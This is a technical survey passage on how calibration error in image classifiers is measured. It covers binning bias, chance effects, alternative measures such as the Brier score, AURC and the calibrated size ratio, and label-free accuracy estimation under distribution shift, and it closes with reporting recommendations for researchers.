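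The researchers then drew a set of artificial answers, marked each one right with the probability given by the accuracy curve, and estimated the calibration error with the usual 15 bins. They repeated this many times. The bias of the method is the average estimate minus the true error.

Simulating perfect calibration means setting the true accuracy equal to the confidence, so the true ECE is zero. In one test, the confidences followed those of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and each simulated test set had 200 answers. Across a million such sets, the ECE estimates were systematically well above zero. With 5,000 answers, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated network could still be off by 2 points.

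These figures are somewhat higher than ordinary ECE would be, because Roelofs and colleagues squared the gap in each bin, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

The bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated networks and generally shrank as the true error grew. It also depended on how the confidences were spread. With 200 answers, an estimate of 12 points could mean a true error of 5 points for one spread of confidences and 8 for another.

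### How chance produces a gap

Suppose that 200 images share a confidence of 0.70 and that each answer really has a 70% chance of being right. The expected number of right answers is 140, but a particular test set might have 134 or 147. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap, so an excess and a shortfall both count as error and cannot cancel across test sets. For a bin with n_m images at confidence c, the expected gap is approximately

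$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc} - c\bigr| \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{n_m}}$$

With 200 images and perfect calibration, chance alone produces an average gap between accuracy and confidence of 2.6 percentage points at a confidence of 0.70, but only 0.8 points at 0.98. This is because accuracy varies less between samples when almost every answer is right.

Weighting each bin by its share of the images, w_m, gives the ECE that chance alone produces in a test set of n images:

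$$\text{chance ECE} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{w_m\,c_m\,(1-c_m)}$$

Halving the error in the ECE estimate takes four times as many images. The error is larger when the images are spread over many bins and when their confidences are closer to the middle of the range, and both are often true of unfamiliar images.

For example, suppose a network gives 90% of familiar images a confidence of 0.98 and the other 10% a confidence of 0.70. On shifted images, it gives a fifth of them each of the confidences 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. It is perfectly calibrated on both sets, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 70% and its confidence falls with it. The expected ECE, in percentage points, is nevertheless higher on the shifted images:

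| Images in the test set | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With 1,000 images in each set, ECE would more than triple without any loss of calibration. The comparison is even less fair if the shifted set is smaller, which may happen when labels from a new hospital or camera are expensive. With 10,000 familiar images and 200 shifted ones, ECE would rise from 0.2 to 5.4 points.

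Chance adds much less to the measured gap when the network is truly miscalibrated. In the bin of 200 images at a confidence of 0.70, a true accuracy of 67% gives a true gap of 3 points and an expected measured gap of 3.7. If the true accuracy is 60%, the true gap is 10 points and the expected measured gap is less than a hundredth of a point larger. When the true gap is this large, chance fluctuations in accuracy widen or narrow the measured gap but hardly ever reverse its sign, so they cancel out over repeated tests. This explains why Roelofs and colleagues found the largest bias in the best calibrated networks.

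They also measured how easily a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm could detect miscalibration. The simulated confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Detecting a true error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, the test could reliably detect only true errors above 10 points.

### Estimates with less bias

Roelofs and colleagues proposed an estimate called the monotonic sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two bins that hold equal numbers of answers, then tries three, four and so on until a bin has a lower accuracy than the bin below it. It then uses the previous number of bins. A network's accuracy should rise with its confidence, so a drop probably means that the bins have become too small.

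For the simulated versions of real networks, the sweep had an average absolute bias of 0.35 points, compared with 0.50 points for a debiased estimate from meteorology, which subtracts an allowance for chance from each squared gap. But the debiased estimate was better than the sweep for perfectly calibrated networks. A third method, which replaces bins with a smooth curve, had the least bias for perfectly calibrated networks and the most for realistic ones. The best estimate therefore depends on how miscalibrated the network is, which is what the user is trying to find out. Both the sweep and the debiased estimate were consistently better than using 15 equal-width bins.

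The choice of ECE estimate can affect practical decisions, such as how to recalibrate a network. The researchers used the standard estimate and the sweep to choose between temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin). The two estimates led to different choices for three of the ten networks.

The sweep is less obviously suitable for unfamiliar images. Its designers assumed that any shift between datasets was negligible, but a shift can produce a group of very confident wrong answers. If the more confident half of the answers is less accurate than the other half, the sweep stops at a single bin and reports only the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy.

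### What wide bins hide

Binning can also make a network look better calibrated than it is, because opposite errors cancel inside a bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error.

Binning can hide a large calibration error. Kumar and colleagues show that for any fixed set of bins and any model whose output is a continuous one-to-one function of its input, there is some population for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 49 percentage points. In their construction, the model is overconfident for half the cases in each bin and underconfident for the other half, so the errors cancel.

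Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give a numerical example. A two-class model classifies 450 images with a confidence of 0.52, all incorrectly, and 550 images with a confidence of 0.58, all correctly. With ten bins, all 1,000 images fall in the same bin and ECE is 0.3 points. With 15 bins, a boundary at 0.533 separates the two groups and ECE is 46.5 points.

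Real networks are less extreme, but Kumar and colleagues found a noticeable effect. They tested VGG16, an older convolutional network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 20,000 of the 50,000 validation images to recalibrate the network, 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of images, and 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, the measured error was about 2 points, again as a root mean square. It rose as they added bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice as large. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 and with ordinary ECE.

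However, adding bins also increases the ECE that arises by chance. If the images are spread evenly over the bins, this chance ECE grows with the square root of the number of bins. Unless the estimate corrects for chance, hidden miscalibration therefore doesn't explain all of the rise in ECE as bins are added. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the number of test images. A fixed choice of 15 bins can therefore overestimate the calibration error on a small test set and underestimate it on a large one.

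Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the network's output instead of the measurement. Their method fits a smooth correction to the confidences, groups the corrected values into bins, and replaces each value with its bin's average. The network then outputs only one confidence per bin, so binning no longer hides calibration error, and a large enough test set can measure the true error.

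### Bins of equal width and bins of equal mass

With familiar images, one or two of the standard equal-width bins may hold nearly all of them, leaving only a few in each of the others. The alternative is equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of images and so are narrower where confidences are more crowded.

In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins for realistic networks. Their squared version of the error helps explain why. A bin with confidence c that holds n_m of the n images has a weight of n_m/n, and chance contributes an average squared gap of c(1−c)/n_m. The product is c(1−c)/n, which does not depend on how many images the bin holds. A handful of images at a confidence of 0.50 therefore adds about 13 times as much chance error as hundreds of images at 0.98. Equal-width binning can produce many such sparse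 bins, while equal-mass binning places most bins near the top of the confidence range.

Equal-mass bins also made rankings more stable. Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods for a network trained on CIFAR-10, using several versions of the calibration error and between 10 and 50 bins. When only the number of bins changed, the average correlation between rankings was 0.37 with equal-width bins and 0.59 with equal-mass bins, so the order often changed even with equal-mass bins.

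Changing the type of bin could also change how methods ranked. Temperature scaling ranked first of eight recalibration methods by ordinary ECE, but fifth when ECE was computed with equal-mass bins. Such changes are most likely when the methods have similar errors, as recalibrated networks often do on familiar images.

Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that an equal-mass bin may have to cover a very wide range of confidence to collect enough images when few of the network's predictions fall in that range. Such a bin can hide miscalibration in the way Kumar and colleagues describe.

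### A jump from a tiny change

The true ECE, which uses no bins, has a different weakness in that a tiny change in a network's outputs can change it greatly. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a population of two equally common inputs. One could be a picture of a cat and the other a picture of a dog, with the model outputting the probability of "dog".

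If the model outputs a dog probability of 0.500 for both the cat picture and the dog picture, it is perfectly calibrated, because half of the pictures with that output show a dog. Now suppose it outputs 0.499 for the cat and 0.501 for the dog. Each output belongs to a single picture, so the true frequency of dogs is 0 at 0.499 and 1 at 0.501. The gap between output and frequency is 49.9 points for both pictures, so ECE rises from zero to 49.9 points. Yet the new model is arguably better, since it distinguishes the two animals.

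Binning removes the jump only if both outputs fall in the same bin. With 15 equal-width bins, both fall between 0.467 and 0.533, so ECE stays at zero. With ten bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates them, so the jump remains.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, when the population has finitely many inputs, the ECE can jump only if the model gives exactly the same output to at least two of them. Such ties are rare among all possible models. But Chidambaram and colleagues also construct an example with continuous inputs in which the jump needs no group of tied inputs. In that example, an arbitrarily small change raises the ECE from zero to about 33 points (the paper gives 50 points, but its integral comes to one third).

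To test whether jumps matter in practice, the researchers added random noise to the logits before calculating the error, which produces a smoothed ECE that cannot jump. The results were nearly identical to ordinary binned ECE for various trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so jumps are unlikely to have distorted published figures on these benchmarks. The other errors are still possible, because both versions could contain the same chance gaps.

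### The same model on different inputs

ECE also depends on the mix of inputs, as the example with unrelated images showed. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, treat this sensitivity as a defect. In their simplest example, a two-class model receives two kinds of input. It answers one kind with a confidence of 0.70 and the other with 0.60, and it is right half the time on both. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 points, so ECE is 12 points if the first kind makes up 20% of inputs and 18 points if it makes up 80%.

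They propose the conditional kernel calibration error. For each output of the model, it compares the predicted probabilities with the true class frequencies, and it is designed to depend less on how common each output is. In its simplest form, the measure is 0.10 in this example for any mix that includes both kinds of input.

A larger simulation used inputs x between −1 and 1. The true probability of the positive class was 1/(1 + e^(−x)), but the model always reported 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), which is too extreme except at zero. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic moved the centre of the inputs from −1 to 1 and drew 1,000 inputs at each position. Their ECE estimate clearly varied with position, while the new measure stayed almost constant. They used only three bins per class and included every class probability, so their ECE values are not comparable with the usual ones.

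The true ECE changed along with the estimate. Calculated from the two formulas, it is about 16 points when the inputs centre on 0 and about 28 points when they centre on 0.6. The model's probability is close to the true one near x = 0, but at x = 0.6 it is 0.95 when the true probability is 0.65. An estimate that stayed constant would be a poor one, because ECE is by definition an average over the inputs.

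Whether a measure should stay constant when the mix of cases changes depends on its purpose. If a hospital starts receiving more of the cases on which the model is most overconfident, it will see more confident mistakes and needs a measure that rises with them. Someone checking whether the relationship between confidence and accuracy has changed within each kind of case needs a measure that ignores the mix.

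ECE can serve the second purpose if one records the gap in each bin. In the table of 1,000 images at the start, the gaps were 5, 10 and 5 points, the bins held 10%, 20% and 70% of the images, and ECE was 6 points. Suppose a new set has 30%, 50% and 20% of its images in those bins. If the gaps stayed the same, ECE would be 7.5 points, and any further rise would have to come from a change in the gaps. Moving images between bins can never by itself raise ECE above the widest gap, which is 10 points here.

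With real images, the relation between confidence and accuracy often changes too. At a given confidence, a network may be right more often on easy images than on hard ones. Resampling the test set to include more hard images would then lower the accuracy at that confidence, without any change to the network or to individual images. The conditional kernel measure would also change, because the true frequencies for each output would differ.

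Moskvichev and Sejdinovic also tested a shift in real images, making 1,000 ImageNet pictures up to 50% darker or brighter and running a ResNet and a vision transformer on them. The new measure changed little and always gave the transformer the better score, while under another kernel-based measure the better network depended on the brightness. They could not include ECE, because their version needs a separate bin for every combination of values across the 1,000 classes. They expected the relation between output and true class to stay stable, but it could have changed, because changing the brightness alters the pictures themselves. The new measure's steady values might mean that it was robust or that it missed a real change in calibration.

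### Against a rise of 20 points

On unseen subtypes, ECE often rose by about 20 points. Chance cannot produce such a rise unless the test set is tiny. Since c(1−c) is never more than 0.25, the chance ECE of a perfectly calibrated network with M bins and n images is at most about

$$0.4\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}$$

With 15 bins, chance alone produces an ECE of 11 points for a perfectly calibrated network tested on 200 images, 4.9 on 1,000 and 1.5 on 10,000. The ECE would reach 20 points by chance only if the set were as small as about 60 images. Chance adds even less to the ECE of an overconfident network.

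*Beyond Overconfidence* reports that the ECE of the older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points on the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2. Chance might account for a little of the smallest rise. It is unlikely to explain why ECE fell in the newer networks, because a smaller test set tends to raise the estimate. Differences of a few tenths of a point between recalibration methods are much less reliable, since they can depend on the number and type of bins.

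Miscalibration hidden by wide bins could make the rise in ECE on unseen subtypes look somewhat too large. In ImageNet-25, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 2.5 points on familiar subtypes and 21.7 on unseen ones, a rise of about 19 points. If wide bins hid half of the true error on familiar subtypes, that error would be 5 points and the rise about 17. Su and colleagues found that the type of bin made little difference to the rise.

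The signed gap avoids these problems because it uses no bins and does not count chance shortfalls as positive errors. For the same network, it rose by 19.2 points, and this rise does not depend on how ECE is estimated.

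## Studies that compare ECE with other measures

Even if ECE had no estimation error, a user could not tell from it which answers to trust. Someone who must accept or decline a single answer also needs the model to have good discrimination, meaning that it tends to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

### Two models with an ECE of zero

Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 images and each gets 700 right. The "flat" model assigns every image a confidence of 0.70. The "sorted" model assigns 0.95 to 600 images and gets 570 of them (95%) right. It assigns 0.325 to the other 400 and gets 130 of them (32.5%) right. Both models have an ECE of zero because their accuracy at each confidence level equals that confidence.

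If each model passes 40% of the images to a person, the results differ. The flat model's confidence doesn't distinguish between images, so about 30% of its remaining answers are wrong. The sorted model passes on the 400 images with a confidence of 0.325, and only 5% of its remaining answers are wrong.

An "inflated" model ranks the images in the same order as the sorted model but reports confidences of 0.99 and 0.60 instead of 0.95 and 0.325. Its ECE is 13.4 points, the worst of the three models. But if it declines to classify the same 400 images, it is also wrong on only 5% of the rest.

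### How a proper score splits

The Brier score separates all three models. Here it is simplest to apply it only to whether the answer is right, so its values differ from those for the whole probability vector. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C the confidence, A the accuracy among all images with that confidence, and a the overall accuracy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-R)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-A)^2\bigr] + a(1-a) - \mathrm{Var}(A)$$

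The term E[(C − A)²] is the calibration loss, which is zero for a calibrated model. Var(A) measures discrimination. It is large when accuracy differs greatly between confidence levels, and a larger value lowers the score. The term a(1 − a) depends only on accuracy.

| Model | ECE | Calibration loss | a(1 − a) | Var(A) | Brier score | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
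| Sorted | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.094 | 0.116 | 0.86 |
| Inflated | 13.4 points | 0.031 | 0.210 | 0.094 | 0.147 | 0.86 |

The inflated model has a better Brier score than the flat one because its discrimination outweighs its miscalibration. Log loss splits similarly. But the total alone doesn't show what is wrong with a model, since a perfectly calibrated model with weaker discrimination could also score 0.147. Distribution shift makes the total harder to interpret. If accuracy falls from 91% to 61%, a(1 − a) rises from 0.08 to 0.24, so the Brier score worsens even if the other two terms stay the same.

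### Why one temperature cannot repair a poor ranking

Recalibration can turn the inflated model into the sorted one by replacing 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.60 with 0.325. It can't do the same for the flat model, because any function of its confidence gives all 1,000 images the same value. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state the general rule that a strictly increasing function of a score leaves its AUROC unchanged.

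With two classes, temperature scaling keeps images in the same order of confidence. With three or more, its effect also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, so it can reorder some images. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and another has 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. A temperature of 2 lowers their confidences to 0.52 and 0.56, which reverses their order. This may help or harm the ranking, because the temperature contains no information about which individual answers are right.

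### Lower ECE with worse failure prediction

Failure prediction means using a network's confidence to pick out its wrong answers. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether methods that improve calibration also help with failure prediction. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives, including label smoothing, mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels) and focal loss (which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently).

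They measured AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). AURC is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is 30% for the flat model and about 11% for the sorted and inflated ones. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training | ECE (points) | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | Ordinary | 4.14 | 0.908 | 0.99% |
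| ResNet-110 | Mixup | 2.97 | 0.869 | 1.51% |
| ResNet-110 | Focal loss | 1.60 | 0.907 | 1.07% |
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 2.96 | 0.929 | 0.62% |
| DenseNet | Mixup | 1.39 | 0.912 | 0.86% |
| DenseNet | Focal loss | 1.36 | 0.923 | 0.72% |

Mixup lowered ResNet-110's ECE by more than a quarter but raised its AURC by about half. Label smoothing did more harm, lowering the same network's AUROC to 0.819 and raising its AURC to 2.45%. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods often just match average confidence to accuracy, which can leave right and wrong answers less well separated. They also found that temperature scaling did not improve failure prediction.

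Their conclusion that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for this purpose needs some qualification. Focal loss gave ResNet-110 the lowest ECE in the table and hardly changed its AUROC, so lowering ECE doesn't have to make ranking much worse. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered AURC for three of the four networks. For WideResNet, AURC fell from 5.20% to 5.05% even though AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.878 to 0.875. The error rate, inferred from the published figures, dropped from about 20% to 19%, which more than made up for the poorer ranking.

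These tests used only familiar images. In a longer follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extend the criticism to methods designed to detect out-of-distribution images. They found that these methods make networks underconfident in right answers on familiar images, which makes wrong answers harder to identify by their low confidence. They propose training towards "flat minima", settings of the weights where small changes hardly affect the loss, and report that this improves failure prediction under covariate shift as well.

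### Failure detection across kinds of shift

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that AUROC can mislead when a method changes the network as well as its confidence. A method that adds easily spotted mistakes may raise AUROC but leave the user worse off. ConfidNet, which trains an additional module to estimate confidence, had a higher AUROC than averaging over dropout on both CIFAR datasets. But dropout made the network more accurate and had the lower (better) AURC, at 6.7% against 7.3% on CIFAR-100.

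They also object to proper scores for this purpose, because these measure ranking and calibration together and can't assess a confidence score that isn't a probability. They criticize the usual test of out-of-distribution detection because it rewards a detector for keeping familiar images even when the network misclassifies them. They recommend AURC as the main measure, since it combines the network's accuracy with the quality of the ranking.

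Their benchmark covers corruptions, unseen subtypes, new hospitals and camera locations, and new classes. The table gives AURC, in percent, for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. For the tests with new classes, the researchers left out familiar images that the network had misclassified.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Softmax with dropout | Largest logit | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
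| Familiar | 7.0 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Unseen subtypes | 23.0 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| Corrupted | 28.9 | 26.9 | 31.2 | 29.0 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| New classes: house numbers | 53.3 | 54.6 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| New classes: Tiny ImageNet | 32.1 | 31.8 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

The largest logit did best on Tiny ImageNet but was worse than softmax with dropout on familiar images, unseen subtypes and corruptions. Over all the datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat the softmax baselines, with or without dropout, across a realistic range of failures. Softmax confidence was still much worse under shift than on familiar images, with an AURC more than three times as high on unseen subtypes (higher is worse).

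The same study also found that rounding can spoil the ranking of answers by confidence. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, many very high confidences become exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the answers. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the model's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. ECE would not have revealed the problem, since rounding changes each confidence by less than a millionth.

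AURC averages over every level of coverage, including levels nobody would choose, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that some users should look at a particular range instead. It also doesn't use the numerical values of the confidences, so it can't show whether a threshold chosen on familiar images will still work after a shift.

### Calibration loss and the cost of decisions

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, argues for replacing ECE with the calibration loss from a proper score. One way to estimate this loss is to recalibrate the model and measure how much the score improves. For the inflated model, the Brier score would fall from 0.147 to 0.116, so miscalibration accounts for 21% of the original score. Ferrer considers this kind of measure easier to interpret than ECE and more general, partly because it applies directly to several classes.

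However, the result depends on the recalibration method. A single temperature may not correct all of the miscalibration, and a flexible method fitted on few images may fit noise. Like ECE, calibration loss can also miss errors when familiar and unfamiliar images get the same confidence, because opposite errors in the two groups can cancel.

Ferrer recommends evaluating decisions by their expected cost, which assigns a cost to each combination of true class and decision and averages these costs over the test set. A decision doesn't have to name a class; a doctor might order more tests, for example. Dividing the expected cost by that of the best fixed decision gives a reference point, since a value above 1 means the user would do better to ignore the model.

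Ranking answers by confidence is not enough either, for the same reason. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for declining, so a user who believes the confidences accepts any answer with confidence above 0.50.

| Model | Images declined | Cost per image | Cost relative to always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Sorted | 400 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Inflated | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

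The inflated model ranks the images as well as the sorted one, but its 0.60 falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Its ranking doesn't help here until someone recalibrates the model or moves the threshold, and both normally require labels.

In a recent study of language models that judge other models' answers, Afrin and Shihab use two proper scores, the Brier score and log loss, as their main measures and ECE as a secondary one. They reason that a constant, uninformative predictor could otherwise look strong merely because its confidence matched the average, as the flat model's does.

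### The calibrated size ratio

A wrong answer at 0.999999 is a much worse failure than one at 0.95, but ECE barely distinguishes them. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, therefore propose the calibrated size ratio (CSR), which weights each wrong answer by how improbable its confidence made it:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

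Here N is the number of answers and c_i the confidence of answer i. The ratio is 1 for a perfectly calibrated model, apart from chance variation. A value of 10 means one would expect such errors from a calibrated test set ten times as large. The flat and sorted models both have a CSR of 1, and the inflated model has a CSR of 3.7.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that ECE can stay below 1/N while CSR exceeds any chosen value, as long as the model gives at least one wrong answer. If the sorted model's confidence in one wrong answer increased from 0.95 to 0.999999, ECE would rise by about 0.005 points, but CSR would rise from 1 to about 1,001.

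They tested the measure on 15 real datasets with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, so their results are not about convolutional networks. The table shows how recalibration affected it:

| Recalibration | Average accuracy | Average CSR | Datasets with CSR more than 3 standard deviations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 1.12 | 2 |
| Isotonic regression | 85.5% | 326,167 | 10 |
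| Platt scaling | 85.5% | 0.90 | 0 |

Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the scores. Isotonic regression can assign a confidence of exactly 1 wherever all the held-out answers were right, and a single later mistake at that confidence then dominates the result. CSR is undefined at a confidence of 1, so the confidences must first be capped slightly below it. An average of 326,167 therefore shows that some mistakes occurred where their stated chance was almost zero, but it doesn't show how common they were.

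CSR adds a sensitive check for mistakes made with near-total confidence. It doesn't measure discrimination, as the flat and sorted models show, and overconfidence can still cancel out underconfidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore pair it with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of all reported confidence that belongs to right answers, which is 0.70 for the flat model and 0.83 for the sorted one. They also convert CSR into a "risk probability", which measures how surprising the result would be for a calibrated model, not the probability that the model is overconfident. They warn that it may mislead if the images change after the test.

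### Estimating accuracy without labels

ECE, proper scores, CSR and AURC all require the correct labels, which a deployed system usually lacks. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from the system's own confidences. The simplest method, difference of confidences, assumes that accuracy falls as much as mean confidence does. On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 91.0% on familiar subtypes, and its mean confidence fell by 11.1 points on unseen ones. The method would therefore predict an accuracy of 79.9% on the unseen subtypes, but the true figure was 60.7%. The error of 19.2 points equals the rise in the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, so the method fails exactly when the two change by different amounts. A more refined version uses regression to learn how the fall in accuracy relates to the fall in confidence.

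Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses a confidence threshold to estimate a network's accuracy on new images. If the network is right on 90% of familiar images, ATC sets the threshold at the confidence that 90% of those images exceed. If 75% of the new images exceed that threshold, ATC estimates that the network is right on 75% of them.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods include several based on confidence and one based on how often different models agree. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their true accuracies.

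| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A | Unusually difficult photographs | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
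| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new source | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert | The patient group with the worst results | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

ATC had a correlation above 0.7, the benchmark's threshold for an effective method, on 19 of the 29 datasets, and difference of confidences on only five. Both worked well on CIFAR-10-C, but on the chest X-rays in CheXpert, ATC was almost useless and difference of confidences tended to rank the worse models higher. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence in certain groups explains such failures. In a collection of portraits, for example, models learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently classify blond men as not blond.

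A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a perfect rank correlation of 1. The benchmark is therefore more useful for choosing among models than for estimating how often one model is wrong.

An earlier experiment shows why no fixed conversion from mean confidence to accuracy can work. In *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021) gradually degraded CIFAR-10 images by either adding noise or fading them towards a constant colour. When a ResNet-18 had the same mean confidence of 86.3% on both kinds of image, its accuracy was 24.7% on the noisy images and 47.4% on the faded ones.

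In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) proves that a perfect method for calibrating a classifier under shift, estimating how common each class is, or predicting accuracy would also solve the other two problems. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled new data without assumptions about how the labels have changed. For example, suppose two hospitals had identical images and scores, but the same answers were right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. A confidence of 0.50 would be wrong by 25 points in both, and any other value would be worse in one of them.

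A few labels can help more than an elaborate estimate. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments with language models, fitting a temperature on only 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the old task. For an image classifier, 100 labelled images would give the signed gap with a standard error of roughly 5 points, small enough to detect a gap of 20 points. ECE with 15 bins would be much less reliable on so few images, because chance alone could add as much as 15 points.

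### The case for keeping ECE

ECE has advantages over the Brier score and log loss. An ECE of 22 points means that confidence and accuracy differ by 22 points on average, while a Brier score of 0.21 has no such plain meaning. ECE also corresponds directly to the reliability diagram, which shows the confidence levels where the gaps occur. Unlike log loss, ECE isolates miscalibration, which is why it made ResNet-110's overconfidence visible in the 2017 comparison.

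ECE's technical weaknesses hardly matter for gross miscalibration, such as that of ResNet-50 on unseen subtypes. The signed gap would also reveal that error, but ECE can detect opposite errors in different bins, which cancel in the signed gap. It therefore makes sense to keep ECE as a supplement, but not to rank models by it alone.

### What to report on shifted data

Five figures cover most of what a user needs to know:

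| Figure | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answers are right | Whether confidence gave any warning |
| Mean confidence | What an operator can observe without labels | Whether that confidence is justified |
| Signed gap | The direction and size of the average error in confidence | Opposite errors that cancel |
| Brier score or log loss | The overall quality of the probabilities | Which part of the score has changed |
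| AUROC, or the error rate at a stated coverage | Whether low confidence identifies wrong answers | Whether the numerical values are right |

Researchers should report these figures and the number of images separately for familiar images and for each kind of shift. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, the signed gap would then show that confidence fell too little on unseen subtypes, and the AUROC would show that confidence had also become less useful for identifying wrong answers.

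Researchers should also report separate figures for images with no right answer. They should use the ranking measure to compare these images with familiar ones, and state how they scored the answers.
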